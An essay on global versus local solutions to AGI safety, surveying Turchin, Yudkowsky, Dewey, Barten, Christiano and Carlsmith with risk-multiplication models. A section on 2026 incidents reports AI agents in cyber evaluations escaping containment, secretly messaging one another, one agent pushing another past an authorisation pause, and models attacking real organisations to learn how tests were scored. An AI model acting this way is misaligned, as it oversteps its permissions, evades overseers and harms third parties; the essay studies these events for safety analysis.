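# Global and Local Solutions to the AGI Safety Problem

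## What separates a local solution from a global one

AGI safety is the problem of keeping very capable artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, including work that is new to it, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) explain why such systems could be dangerous without malice. Extra resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal, so a powerful AI that is indifferent to people could still destroy them.

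Many proposed solutions are local, meaning that they make one AI system, or one developer's systems, safe. Examples are alignment, which makes an AI pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and boxing, which confines an AI so that it can affect the outside world only through controlled channels. Suppose a company runs its AGI on computers with no network connection and lets two trained employees read the output. If the confinement works, that AGI hurts nobody, but a rival's AGI is as dangerous as before. A global solution keeps any AI in the world from causing a catastrophe. A treaty would be one if every state joined it, banned the training of AIs above a safe size, and let inspectors check its data centres.

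Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) drew this distinction in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, adding that a local solution can reach the whole world if some outside "transfer mechanism" carries it there. An international agreement could oblige every developer to use the company's box, or the company could sell it to them. Alternatively, the first AI built with a given safety method could become the only power in the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a power a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own rule. No treaty would then be needed, because the singleton would prevent any unsafe AI from arising.

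Some local solutions cannot grow into global ones, and others can do so only by unethical or dangerous means, so Turchin and colleagues argue that anyone comparing two ways of making an AI safe should also compare how each would spread. A method that protects the world only if its owner overpowers every rival may be a worse choice than a slightly less effective method that rivals would willingly buy. They name five local approaches that they expect to scale most safely but leave the final choice open, since it depends on unknowns such as the speed of AI progress. They assume that superhuman AI is possible in this century and that world politics will look roughly as it does now when such AI arrives.

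*Global and Local Solutions to the AGI Safety Problem* defines a global solution slightly inconsistently. In the abstract, a global solution must ensure that any AI on Earth is not dangerous, but in the introduction it only has to affect any potential AI in the world. Many of the measures listed in the paper meet only the weaker definition. Public ridicule of AI research, or a drain of talent out of the field, would affect every project without making any of the resulting AIs safe. The stricter definition is more useful because it excludes measures that only give people more time to make AI safe.

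### Five outcomes and four families

Safety can also mean more or less, depending on what people hope to save. Turchin and colleagues rank the possible outcomes by human well-being:

1. "Last man": at least one human being survives the creation of strong AI, perhaps as an upload (a mind copied into a computer) or in a kind of zoo.
2. "AI survivors": a group of people survives, for instance because the AI halts or leaves Earth, and may rebuild civilisation to some extent.
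3. "No AI": no AI catastrophe happens because there is no AI to cause one, whether through an enforced ban or because the technology never gets that far.
4. "Better now": civilisation carries on in almost its present form, and AI helps it to cure diseases, slow ageing and prevent crime.
5. "Infinite good": a benevolent superintelligence serves human values to a degree that people today cannot describe.

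They accept the last three outcomes and reject the first two, which they associate with extreme suffering and a risk of extinction. The ranking covers only where the world ends up, not the sacrifices needed to get there or the chance of success. This explains how they can accept "No AI" as an outcome yet reject it as a policy. They think a world without AI would forgo too many benefits, and that the pressure to build AI is too strong for a ban to work.

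Global solutions can be sorted into four families. "No AI" covers bans, limits on scarce inputs such as chip factories, and the destruction of laboratories. Under "one AI", the first powerful AI becomes dominant and prevents the creation of others. It might be a superintelligence or an AI Nanny, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed as an AI of limited power that watches the world and stops more dangerous systems from appearing. "Many AIs" relies on a network of systems that check one another. The theory is that their combined intelligence exceeds that of any rogue AI (an AI that acts against human intentions and that no one can stop by ordinary means), and that a variety of goals protects against a mistake in any one of them. Under "humans inside AI", people become part of the system, for example through brain implants, uploads, or organisations that improve themselves with staff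 and machines working together.

### How many proposals are local

The case for studying global solutions separately rests partly on the claim that most earlier proposals are local. Turchin and colleagues apply this claim to Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey in particular, but don't give a count. The survey is a fair test of the claim because Sotala and Yampolskiy set out to map the whole field. They use three categories: societal proposals, external constraints on what an AGI can do, and internal constraints, which make an AGI safe through its design.

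Both external and internal constraints act on a particular machine or its surroundings, and neither restrains a developer elsewhere who chooses not to use them. The main example of an external constraint is confinement, also called boxing. Internal constraints include value learning, in which an AGI works out what people value; human-like architectures; "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions; and deliberate weaknesses in a system's motivation.

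Sotala and Yampolskiy list five societal proposals: do nothing, integrate AGIs into society, regulate research, merge with machines, and relinquish AGI. Doing nothing is neither a local nor a global solution. Its defenders believe that AGI is remote or that the risk is small, and a couple of writers hold that human extinction would not matter. Relinquishing AGI works only if it is global, since one country's abstention leaves the others free to build it. Merging with machines is meant to keep people competitive so that AGIs cannot gain excessive power. It corresponds to the "humans inside AI" family in the 2019 paper.

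Integration also aims to be a global solution, but it depends on a local one. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, wants a legal order that both humans and AGIs have an interest in upholding, in which AGIs respect human property because they get what they want through trade. This order would bind every AGI in the society. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that some AGIs may never adopt cooperative values, so the order would need strong enforcement. Once AGIs hold great power, humans and narrow AIs (systems limited to particular tasks) could not enforce it alone. Safe AGIs would have to help, so someone must first know how to build one.

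Proposals for regulation differ in scope. One would set up review boards for AGI research, modelled on the boards that oversee university research in medicine and the social sciences. Another, by the American judge Richard Posner, would let a federal board forbid projects that put human survival at undue risk. A national board could bind every developer in its country but none outside it, so it falls between a local solution and a global one. The 2019 scheme has no name for this middle category, which would include much actual law. Wilson's plan, the most detailed in the survey, is global. Under a new treaty, a body of experts would decide whether a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern", and states would then have to regulate it or even prohibit it for a time. The regulation heading also includes McGinnis's advice that governments should fund safe AGI research rather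 than regulate, which amounts to paying for local solutions.

In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy pick out seven proposals as the most promising. Five are local: confinement, Oracle AI, motivational weaknesses, value learning and human-like architectures. The other two, regulation and merging with machines, are societal. The claim that most proposals are local therefore holds for the survey's technical categories and its favourites, but not for its societal category, where the proposals mostly aim at a whole country or the whole world. The claim also depends on what one counts. Turchin and colleagues list dozens of global ideas, old and new, but many get only a single line, so global solutions were perhaps more undeveloped than scarce.

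Sotala and Yampolskiy had warned earlier that making only some AGIs safe is not enough, a point they said is often forgotten. They wrote that any answer to catastrophic risk needs a mechanism by which most AGIs, "or perhaps even 'nearly all'", either start out safe or cannot do considerable harm. That standard is looser than the 2019 paper's, which covers any AI on Earth. Whether "nearly all" is enough depends on how much damage the remaining few could cause, and an earlier writer had built his classification around that uncertainty.

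### Yudkowsky's "local": who has to act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to treat AI as a risk to human survival, had used "local" in a different sense a decade before. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he classified strategies by whose cooperation they require. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, so a single holdout can ruin it. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large existing group, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the states in the United Nations. A local strategy needs only a concentrated effort with enough will, talent and money to accomplish one particular task.

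Yudkowsky considers unanimous strategies unworkable, although people keep proposing them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed after decades of work, but he warns that history books focus on the movements that had an impact and neglect the far greater number that had none. He usually finds local strategies the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing the politics of the whole world. He classes speeding up a desirable technology as a local strategy and slowing down a dangerous one as a majoritarian strategy, while giving up a technology altogether tends to require unanimity. The 2019 paper's "no AI" family would therefore fall largely into the class he considers unworkable.

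He argues that the kind of strategy that could work for AI depends on what one AI can do to the world and what other AIs can do about it. He describes four situations. "Safe" here replaces his term "Friendly", which describes an AI whose goals remain good for people even as it improves itself.

| Strategy the situation calls for | What an unsafe AI can do | What safe AIs can do |
|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself | A majority of safe AIs can protect the world from an unsafe minority |
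| Local, easy version | The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself | A single safe AI, working with human institutions, can fend off any number of unsafe ones |
| Local, hard version | The first AI past a key threshold can wipe out humanity | If that first AI is safe, it can stop hostile AIs from arising or doing harm, or secure human survival in some other way |
| Unanimous | One AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of the safe ones | No AI is strong enough to stop researchers from building one AI after another |

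Yudkowsky thinks the hard local version is the most likely because he expects sharp jumps in intelligence. One possible threshold for such a jump is the point at which self-improvement sustains itself. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 1.0006 further improvements, the process keeps going, but at 0.9994 it dies out. A tiny difference in design could therefore separate an AI that stalls from one that overtakes every competitor. He admits that he cannot calculate this precisely. He argues for preparing for the hard case partly out of caution, since an AI built to stay safe through a sudden jump should also be safe if progress is slow, but an AI built for slow progress may not be safe through a sudden jump. If no jump comes, he would switch to making a majority of AIs safe.

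He sees no hope in the unanimous situation. He compares it to dealing cards from a deck, where whoever keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs. The comparison also counts against AIs that their makers deliberately limit to a fixed level of ability. However safe each one is, such AIs make no difference to the final result unless they can defeat unlimited ones or prevent their creation.

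The hard local strategy is local in who acts but global in what it affects, because one team has to succeed only once to protect everybody. Boxing a company's own AGI is local in both respects, and a worldwide ban is global in both. A worldwide effort could also produce a local solution, for example if fifty governments founded a joint laboratory and aligned a single AGI there that had no means of restraining others.

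Turchin and colleagues recognise part of this. Under the heading "Local action to affect other AIs globally", they discuss espionage and the idea that a leading laboratory could take the easy research results first, so that no rival leaps ahead by finding them. In an earlier version of the paper, *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger also planned to ask whether a local power, such as a state or a foundation, could start each solution or whether it needed a global authority. They noted that some solutions are unworkable for now because the world has no such authority apart from a weak United Nations. The published introduction drops that question and classifies solutions only by the number of AIs.

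Yudkowsky's scheme rests on the questionable premise that human decisions cannot change whether a single defector can cause a global catastrophe. He treats this as a fact about possible minds, as fixed as the speed of light. If he is right, people can only discover which row of the table describes their world. Turchin and colleagues suppose that people have some influence over it. They suggest, for example, that interventions might flatten the curve of self-improvement, so that several AIs reach superintelligence at about the same time and hold one another in balance. They give no evidence that anyone could bring this about. Still, the damage a defector can do depends partly on the defences it meets, and people decide how much to spend on those.

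### Two weak points in the 2019 scheme

Aligning a dominant first AI can be both a local and a global solution. The work is local because it concerns one system, but Turchin and colleagues place the AI's takeover among the global solutions. They acknowledge the overlap, writing that "one AI" solutions are implemented locally but affect the whole globe through the singleton's power. Dominance therefore has two roles in their account, as a mechanism that carries a local solution to the rest of the world and as a family of global solutions in its own right. Whether the same engineering turned out to be local or global would depend on later events. If the aligned AI pulled far enough ahead to suppress all others, solving local safety would provide global safety, but if five rivals arrived within the month, the aligned AI might protect only its owner's customers.

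The distinction between local and global solutions holds for whole plans, though not for single techniques. A whole plan has two parts, a way of making an AI safe and a way of dealing with everyone else's AIs. Examples are alignment combined with dominance, and boxing combined with a treaty that makes boxing compulsory. A ban has only the second part, because it leaves no AGI to make safe. The complaint that most proposals are local then means that most of them lack the second part. This version of the complaint is more exact, and the survey's technical proposals support it.

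The other weak point is the principle behind the four families. Turchin and colleagues state that all global solutions depend on "one main variable", the number of different AI systems that people will eventually create, but their own classification does not fit this principle well. Under "one AI" they include Comprehensive AI Services, the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of superintelligence as a collection of many narrow tools without goals of their own. They also include selling safety methods to other developers, which makes sense only if there are other developers. They treat AI Services as one form of an "AI-medium", a technology spread so widely that it has no single centre, but later list the medium under "many AIs" as the case in which the number of AIs is almost infinite. The fourth family, "humans inside AI", does not fit well either, because it describes what an AI is made of and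 could involve one upload governing the world or millions sharing it. The earlier version's highlights mention only three classes: none, one and many.

More seriously, the number of AIs looks like a result of other causes. Turchin and colleagues say it depends on the speed of self-improvement, the number of teams at work, and whether individual intelligence has an upper limit. Anyone who wanted to bring about one of the four futures would have to act on those causes.

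One of the paper's anonymous reviewers made a similar point. In the peer-review record that the journal published with Turchin and colleagues' paper, the third reviewer doubted that the classification contributed much, saying that the division into four "doesn't take much thinking about", and asked which drivers would determine the outcome. The same reviewer objected to unstated assumptions, including that today's geopolitical order and the pursuit of profit would continue unchanged. The second reviewer found that the text mainly surveyed other people's work. Both eventually accepted the paper. Turchin and colleagues replied that they had shifted its focus from classification to the relation between local and global solutions, so the rule about choosing a local solution by how it will spread is prominent because of the review. None of the three reviewers mentioned the overlap in the case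 of a dominant first AI.

The reply left the question about drivers largely open, and Yudkowsky's four situations come closer to answering it than a count of AIs does. Two worlds could each have a hundred AIs, ninety-nine of them safe, and still turn out differently. In one, the safe AIs notice the unsafe one and contain it, while in the other it releases an engineered virus before any of them can react. The difference is the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to attack compared with those needed to protect against the attack. In their own list, Turchin and colleagues specify that where several sovereign AIs coexist, the AIs must be better at defence than at offence.

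## Why one safe AI does not remove the danger from the others

A company that makes its own AGI perfectly safe removes one source of danger but leaves every other project as dangerous as before. How much this reduces the total risk depends on how many other projects there are and how risky each one is. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, considered a future in which every AI project carries some existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). In his scenario, the risk comes from a fast takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to respond. He argued that under these conditions, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk.

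### How small risks multiply

The claim follows from the rule for combining independent chances. If a project causes a catastrophe with probability r, humanity survives that project with probability 1 − r. To survive two projects it has to survive the first and then the second, so the two chances multiply. For n projects with risks r₁ to rₙ, the chance of survival S is

S = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

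If each of n projects carries the same risk r, the chance of survival simplifies to (1 − r)ⁿ. Each new project reduces that chance by the same percentage, so it decays exponentially. At a 2% risk per project, the chance of survival falls below 50% with the 35th project.

The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the existential risk of an AI project or knows how many such projects there will be.

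| Case | Calculation | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 projects at 2% each | 0.98¹⁰⁰ | 13% |
| 10 projects perfectly safe, the other 90 at 2% | 0.98⁹⁰ | 16% |
| All 100 projects at 0.2% | 0.998¹⁰⁰ | 82% |
| 10 projects at 2%, after which the period of risk ends | 0.98¹⁰ | 82% |

If ten of the 100 developers achieved perfect safety, the chance of survival would rise by only three percentage points. Cutting every developer's risk to a tenth of its original level would raise that chance to 82%. Reaching 82% through perfect safety alone would require 90 developers to achieve it. These figures assume that the safe AIs do nothing about the other projects. If the first AI protected the world against later ones, it would end the sequence of risks.

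Projects may not be the right thing to count. Dewey counted uses instead in *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014), the slides for an earlier talk. In the accident he describes, somebody misuses a system that is extremely good at inference and planning, without meaning any harm. The system then acquires resources and neutralises threats to itself, with side effects across the world. Dewey thought such an accident becomes likely over many uses. If we count uses, a laboratory that runs its system a million times contributes a million factors to the product. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run, also adds a factor with each run, and its developer has no control over most of those runs.

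The last row of the table is the kind of outcome that Dewey was looking for. He found four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk:

- international coordination
- a sovereign AI, which Turchin and colleagues describe as a superintelligence acting independently on a global scale
- an AI-empowered project, in which the group that controls a powerful AI uses it to end the danger
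- some other decisive technological advantage

Any solution would have to work even if governments nationalised or restricted AI projects. It would also have to account for the control problem, which is the difficulty, beyond building a powerful AI, of keeping it within its makers' intentions. Finally, it would have to allow for the possibility that many projects might be unable or unwilling to pay for a robust solution to the control problem.

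Safety engineering was the first option in the 2014 slides, but it is not one of the four classes. This may be because better engineering only lowers r, the risk from each project, in the formula. The chance of survival is still multiplied across projects, so any fixed risk above zero eventually brings it close to zero. With a risk of 0.2% per project, the chance of survival falls below one half at the 347th project. In the slides, Dewey judged that planning and enacting a complete solution was probably too hard because people lacked the information. He suggested working instead on how well informed and coordinated people would be when the danger came, and on how much they would know about technical safety.

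### The least careful developer

The projects in the table are all alike, apart from the ten perfect ones, but real developers differ. The overall chance of survival is the product of each developer's chance of avoiding catastrophe, so it can't be higher than the riskiest developer's chance. If ninety-nine developers each run a risk of 0.1% and one runs a risk of 30%, the chance of survival is 63%. Halving the risk at all ninety-nine careful developers raises that chance to 67%, while halving the risk at only the careless one raises it to 77%.

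A single developer can endanger everybody even without being careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a situation in which several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone. Each judges separately whether the step is a good idea, and each sometimes gets it wrong. Because the step happens if any one of them takes it, the outcome depends on the most optimistic judgement in the group rather than the average one.

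Suppose five developers each have a dangerous system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the chance that at least one releases a dangerous system is 23%. With twenty developers, it is 64%. No developer in this example is reckless. Auctions have a similar problem because the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the object's value.

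Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position be less willing to act alone and take into account that others with similar evidence have held back. A developer that followed this advice would be less likely to make a mistake, but the advice has to reach the most confident developer. Turchin and colleagues mention the unilateralist's curse in one sentence, suggesting that it may increase the activity of groups that believe safe AI is possible.

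Competition can also make developers less careful than they would choose to be. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

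A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 0, a team does not mind who wins safely, and when e = 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They found that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially where risk-taking matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also increases as teams know more about their own skill and one another's.

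When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the equilibrium level of safety for n teams with enmity e is μ/(ne), up to a limit of 1. With μ = 2 and complete enmity (e = 1), two teams choose full safety, but four choose 0.5, a 50% chance of disaster, and ten choose 0.2, an 80% chance. Halving the four teams' enmity would return them to full safety. Information also raises the risk. If the two teams that chose full safety each learn their own skill, the average chance of disaster rises from zero to 33%, and if each also learns its rival's skill, it rises to 42%. A team that finds out it is weak can compete only by cutting safety, and a team with a narrow lead could lose it by being too cautious.

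In the model, when teams know only their own skill, the more skilled ones choose more safety, and the winner is both the most skilled and the most careful. This does not quite support the idea that the least careful team wins, but the winner is still less careful than it would have been without rivals. A new project therefore adds a factor to the product formula and may also raise the risk at existing projects. The exact percentages mean little because the model leaves out that real teams can make agreements, stop racing or misjudge their own safety.

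### Did the failures of 2026 happen independently?

The product formula and the 23% figure both assume that developers fail independently of one another. In a series of incidents in 2026, AI models under test broke into the computers of real organisations. These incidents provide some evidence about whether failures cluster, but little about the size of r, because none came close to threatening human survival.

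The largest incident began at OpenAI in July, during an internal evaluation of how well several of its models could attack software. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents (copies of the models, each working on a task) and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. METR had to rely on AI agents for much of its analysis, though it describes them as often unreliable, and its data missed a small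 part of the activity.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

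The seven hundred agents that joined one attack did not fail independently, because they were copies of a small number of models and influenced one another. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because a step looked unauthorised, and another that then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Anyone who multiplied the risks of single runs as if they were independent would badly misjudge the risk of such an event. However, these agents all came from a single company, while Dewey's argument concerns different projects.

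A second group of incidents provides better evidence for those. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into three organisations in the course of six runs. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published software that ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a very small risk per run still led to break-ins at three organisations. These runs were not independent either, since four of the six hit the same organisation.

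All three incidents took place in tests with an outside contractor, Irregular. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had also broken into an outside service. Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, reports that Meta blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner. That partner was also Irregular, whose spokesperson told Reuters that this was the "exact same" problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. Press reports in the same article say the model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered the internal environment of the company it entered.

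Google's disclosure followed in September. According to Google's account in Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May, again in a test with Irregular. Google had not thought the incidents worth disclosing, because they did not harm the companies. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches in its tests of Google's, Meta's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were all part of one issue. OpenAI therefore also had an incident of this kind, separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

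Four competing companies relied on one supplier, and one fault exposed all of them. Suppose each company had a 10% chance of such a breach in a given year. If the breaches were independent, the chance of all four happening in the same year would be 1 in 10,000, but if they all depended on a single shared fault, it would be 1 in 10. Constantin concludes that the pattern that alarmed people was largely one problem at one supplier, which seems right about the failure of containment.

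But the models behaved differently once they were out. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself otherwise. A newer internal model stopped when it realised that it was on the real internet, and Google says Gemini did the same on all three occasions. The risk from a project is the chance that containment fails multiplied by the chance that the AI then does serious harm. In these cases, the companies shared the chance of containment failing, but the chance of serious harm afterwards varied by model.

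### What correlation does to the formula

If the risks from different projects are correlated, survival is more likely than multiplying each project's chance of safety would suggest, provided that the average risk per project stays the same. In the extreme case, a hundred projects each have a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, but all depend on the same hidden fact, so either all of them cause one or none does. The chance of survival is then 98%, compared with 13% if the risks are independent.

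A less extreme case is more realistic. Perhaps nobody knows whether advanced AI is easy or hard to control. Suppose there is an even chance that it is easy, in which case projects carry no risk, and an even chance that it is hard, in which case each project carries a 4% risk of catastrophe. The average risk per project is still 2%. But the chance of surviving a hundred projects is 51%, because humanity is certain to survive if control is easy and has just under a 2% chance if it is hard. As more projects follow, the chance of survival levels off at 50% instead of falling to zero. Surviving the early projects is also evidence that control is easy. After fifty projects without a catastrophe, the probability that it is easy has risen from 50% to 89%.

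Dewey's decay is therefore too pessimistic as a general forecast if much of the risk comes from shared causes. It still holds in the hard world, which is the case safety work is meant for. Shared causes also mean that a local solution can protect several developers at once. Repairing the test environment at Irregular protects every developer that uses it, so its effect is closer to the third row of the table (everyone's risk falls) than to the second. But developers who share a method also share its mistakes, which matters for any plan that relies on strong AIs to contain weaker ones.

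### Fewer projects, or safer ones

Dewey's argument also depends on there being many dangerous projects, and there may never be many. Training the most capable models takes so much money and computing equipment that perhaps only a handful of developers will ever build an AI that could threaten everyone. If five projects each carry a 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of survival is 90%. But those five might also be the riskiest, since nobody would have built such a system before. If each carried a 20% risk, the chance of survival would be 33%.

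OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities seen in the Hugging Face incident. If that is right, the number of projects able to break into well-defended companies will not stay small for long. Destroying humanity would take far more capability than breaking into companies, so the number of projects that ever become able to do it could still be low. That depends on whether later advances in capability are as easy to copy as the earlier ones.

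The remaining objection is that developers learn. Aviation and medicine became safer with practice, and AI might too. The formula's result depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the first project carries a 2% risk and each later one carries 5% less than the one before it, so that the second carries 1.9%. Over an endless series of projects, the risks then add up to a finite amount, and the chance of survival levels off at about 67%. If the risk stops falling at some level above zero, the chance of survival keeps decaying, but more slowly. If the risk rises because each generation of AI is more powerful than the last, the chance of survival decays faster than Dewey's exponential.

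The 2026 incidents contain evidence that AI developers are learning. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic began its review two days later, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had found three incidents of its own by the next day. Anthropic also says its newest model behaved best, but warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison. The Gemini model stopped every time but was not Google's latest, so its result is not evidence that newer models are safer.

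Events inside OpenAI were less encouraging. In late May, a team there noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet against the rules, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant. Testing resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face was under way by 11 July. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model most responsible for the attack. Experience reduced the risk at a competitor within days, but an earlier warning inside OpenAI had not prevented the attack. Because this evidence is mixed, I would not include a rate of decline in the formula.

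### Does regulation matter more than alignment?

Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, argued in 2023 that people who want to prevent human extinction should prioritize regulation over alignment. He reasons, like Yudkowsky, that safe AIs are irrelevant to survival if they do not stop other projects from building dangerous ones.

Barten sees three ways to remove this danger. First, an aligned AI could carry out a pivotal act, an action that ends the danger from all other AI projects, such as disabling the chips needed to build them. Second, regulation could prevent everyone from obtaining dangerous AI. He defines regulation broadly, as anything that can limit any actor's access to advanced AI for any length of time. Third, defence could turn out to be easier than attack, so that aligned AIs could protect people from unaligned ones indefinitely.

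Barten observed that the leading laboratories did not seem to be planning a pivotal act, and he expects attack to beat defence, which leaves regulation. An aligned AGI might still cure diseases and enrich the economy, but companies have reason enough to pursue those benefits themselves, and Barten would leave them to do the work and to prove that the result is safe. He argues that the rules would have to be almost the same with or without an aligned AGI, because either way many others could run a powerful system without safeguards. He acknowledges that his list may be incomplete and that he is betting on probabilities nobody can measure.

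A simple calculation supports part of this claim. If each of a hundred developers has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of survival is 13.3%. If one of them achieves perfect alignment, it rises to 13.5%. A law that kept the number of projects to ten would raise it to 82%.

One critic of Barten argued that doubt about misalignment is the main obstacle to strict rules, so research demonstrating the danger would be the best way to get them. Barten replied that, in his experience of public debate, people readily believe an AI could have the wrong goals and doubt only that it will be powerful enough to take over. Another critic feared that a state able to prevent unauthorised AI for ever would have to be more stable than any in history, and could use the same powers to make oppression permanent. Barten does not want a permanent ban on AGI, since he would allow systems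 whose makers had shown them to be safe, and he thinks democracy would survive the restrictions. A third critic objected to treating regulation and defensive technology as alternatives, because regulation could buy time to develop technologies that make defence easier, and those technologies could make the rules easier to enforce.

A more central weakness in the argument is that Barten treats alignment as something one laboratory does to one system. If researchers found a method cheap enough for every developer to adopt, and it cut the risk from 2% to 0.2%, the chance of survival would be 82%, the same as under the law. His rules would need such a method too, because their exemption for safe AGI is of little use until somebody knows how to build safe AGI.

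Regulation also has to reach the careless developers. In the earlier example, with ninety-nine careful developers and one careless one, the chance of survival was 63%. A law that shut down all ninety-nine careful developers but missed the careless one would raise it only to 70%.

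## How a safety method reaches other developers, and what stops it

Suppose a laboratory finds a reliable way to keep an advanced AI under control. Other developers become safer only if they learn of the method, can apply it to their own systems and choose to do so. The inventor can publish it, sell it, agree with competitors that all of them will use it, or persuade a government to make it compulsory. Turchin and colleagues would call each of these a transfer mechanism. How well each works depends heavily on what a developer must give up to adopt the method.

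### The price of safety

Many researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, time or money that a developer gives up by building the safe version of a system. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective as anything else people could build with the available technology. He calls it safe if it works the way its users would want, and in particular if they keep control of most of the money or influence it gains. Both properties come in degrees. A safe system with an efficiency of 90% costs about 11% more than the best unsafe one for the same task, while one with an efficiency of 10% costs ten times as much.

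If a system is both safe and fully efficient, hardly anyone has a reason to use an unsafe one, however badly society coordinates. If safety reduces efficiency, some people will choose the unsafe system to earn more, and their resources will grow faster than everyone else's. Christiano estimates that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply the relative influence of unsafe systems by 30 to 1,000 within a decade.

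For example, suppose that unsafe systems start with 1% of the world's resources and that safely invested resources grow by 5% a year. If unsafe investment returned a tenth more, or 5.5%, the unsafe share would still be about 1% after ten years. If it returned ten times as much, or 50%, the share would reach 26%.

A safety method needs less coordination if it keeps AI systems nearly as efficient as unsafe ones. Christiano thinks informal pressure could cover a small efficiency gap, because engineers prefer to work for projects that they believe help people, which puts unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage. A modest gap might need regulation only in the places where AI businesses run most efficiently. If unsafe systems were many times more efficient, governments would need an international agreement strong enough to block them, and he would be surprised if they managed it. He sees a good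 chance that society can handle a 10% gap and thinks it unlikely to handle a tenfold one. He therefore considers it more important to raise safe systems from 10% to 90% of the efficiency of unsafe ones than to raise them from 1% to 10% or from 90% to 100%.

Christiano makes an exception for a very fast takeoff. A first developer far ahead of everyone else could accept a safe AI that was ten times less efficient, because taking ten weeks instead of one to become dominant would make no difference. He doesn't think this is likely.

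Christiano's model measures influence, so it suits a future in which people lose control gradually. It is less reassuring if one unsafe system can cause a catastrophe by itself. In that case, an unsafe share of 1% may be too much, and even a 10% penalty for using the safety method could be dangerous if it tempted a single developer to skip it. He also warns against relying on conclusions that are very sensitive to the model.

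### Developers with little room for error

The same method can also be more useful to one developer than to another. In the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes a developer's capability frontier from its safety range. The frontier is the most powerful AI the developer has developed or deployed so far. The safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could develop or deploy safely. The developer's task is to keep the frontier inside the range.

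Carlsmith names three things that help. Safety progress extends the range of capabilities a developer can handle safely, risk evaluation shows where that range ends, and capability restraint means not going past it. He compares the developer to an expedition in a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak torch for finding it, and capability restraint is the willingness to stand still until the way is clear.

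When there are several developers, some may be less cautious than others, and each may take more risks for fear that a rival will gain power or customers. Suppose a leading laboratory has built systems up to capability level 70 and can safely handle systems up to level 75. A smaller competitor has built systems up to level 60 but can safely handle only level 50, so it is more dangerous than the leader even though its systems are less capable. To become safe by restraint alone, the competitor would have to go back ten levels when it is already behind.

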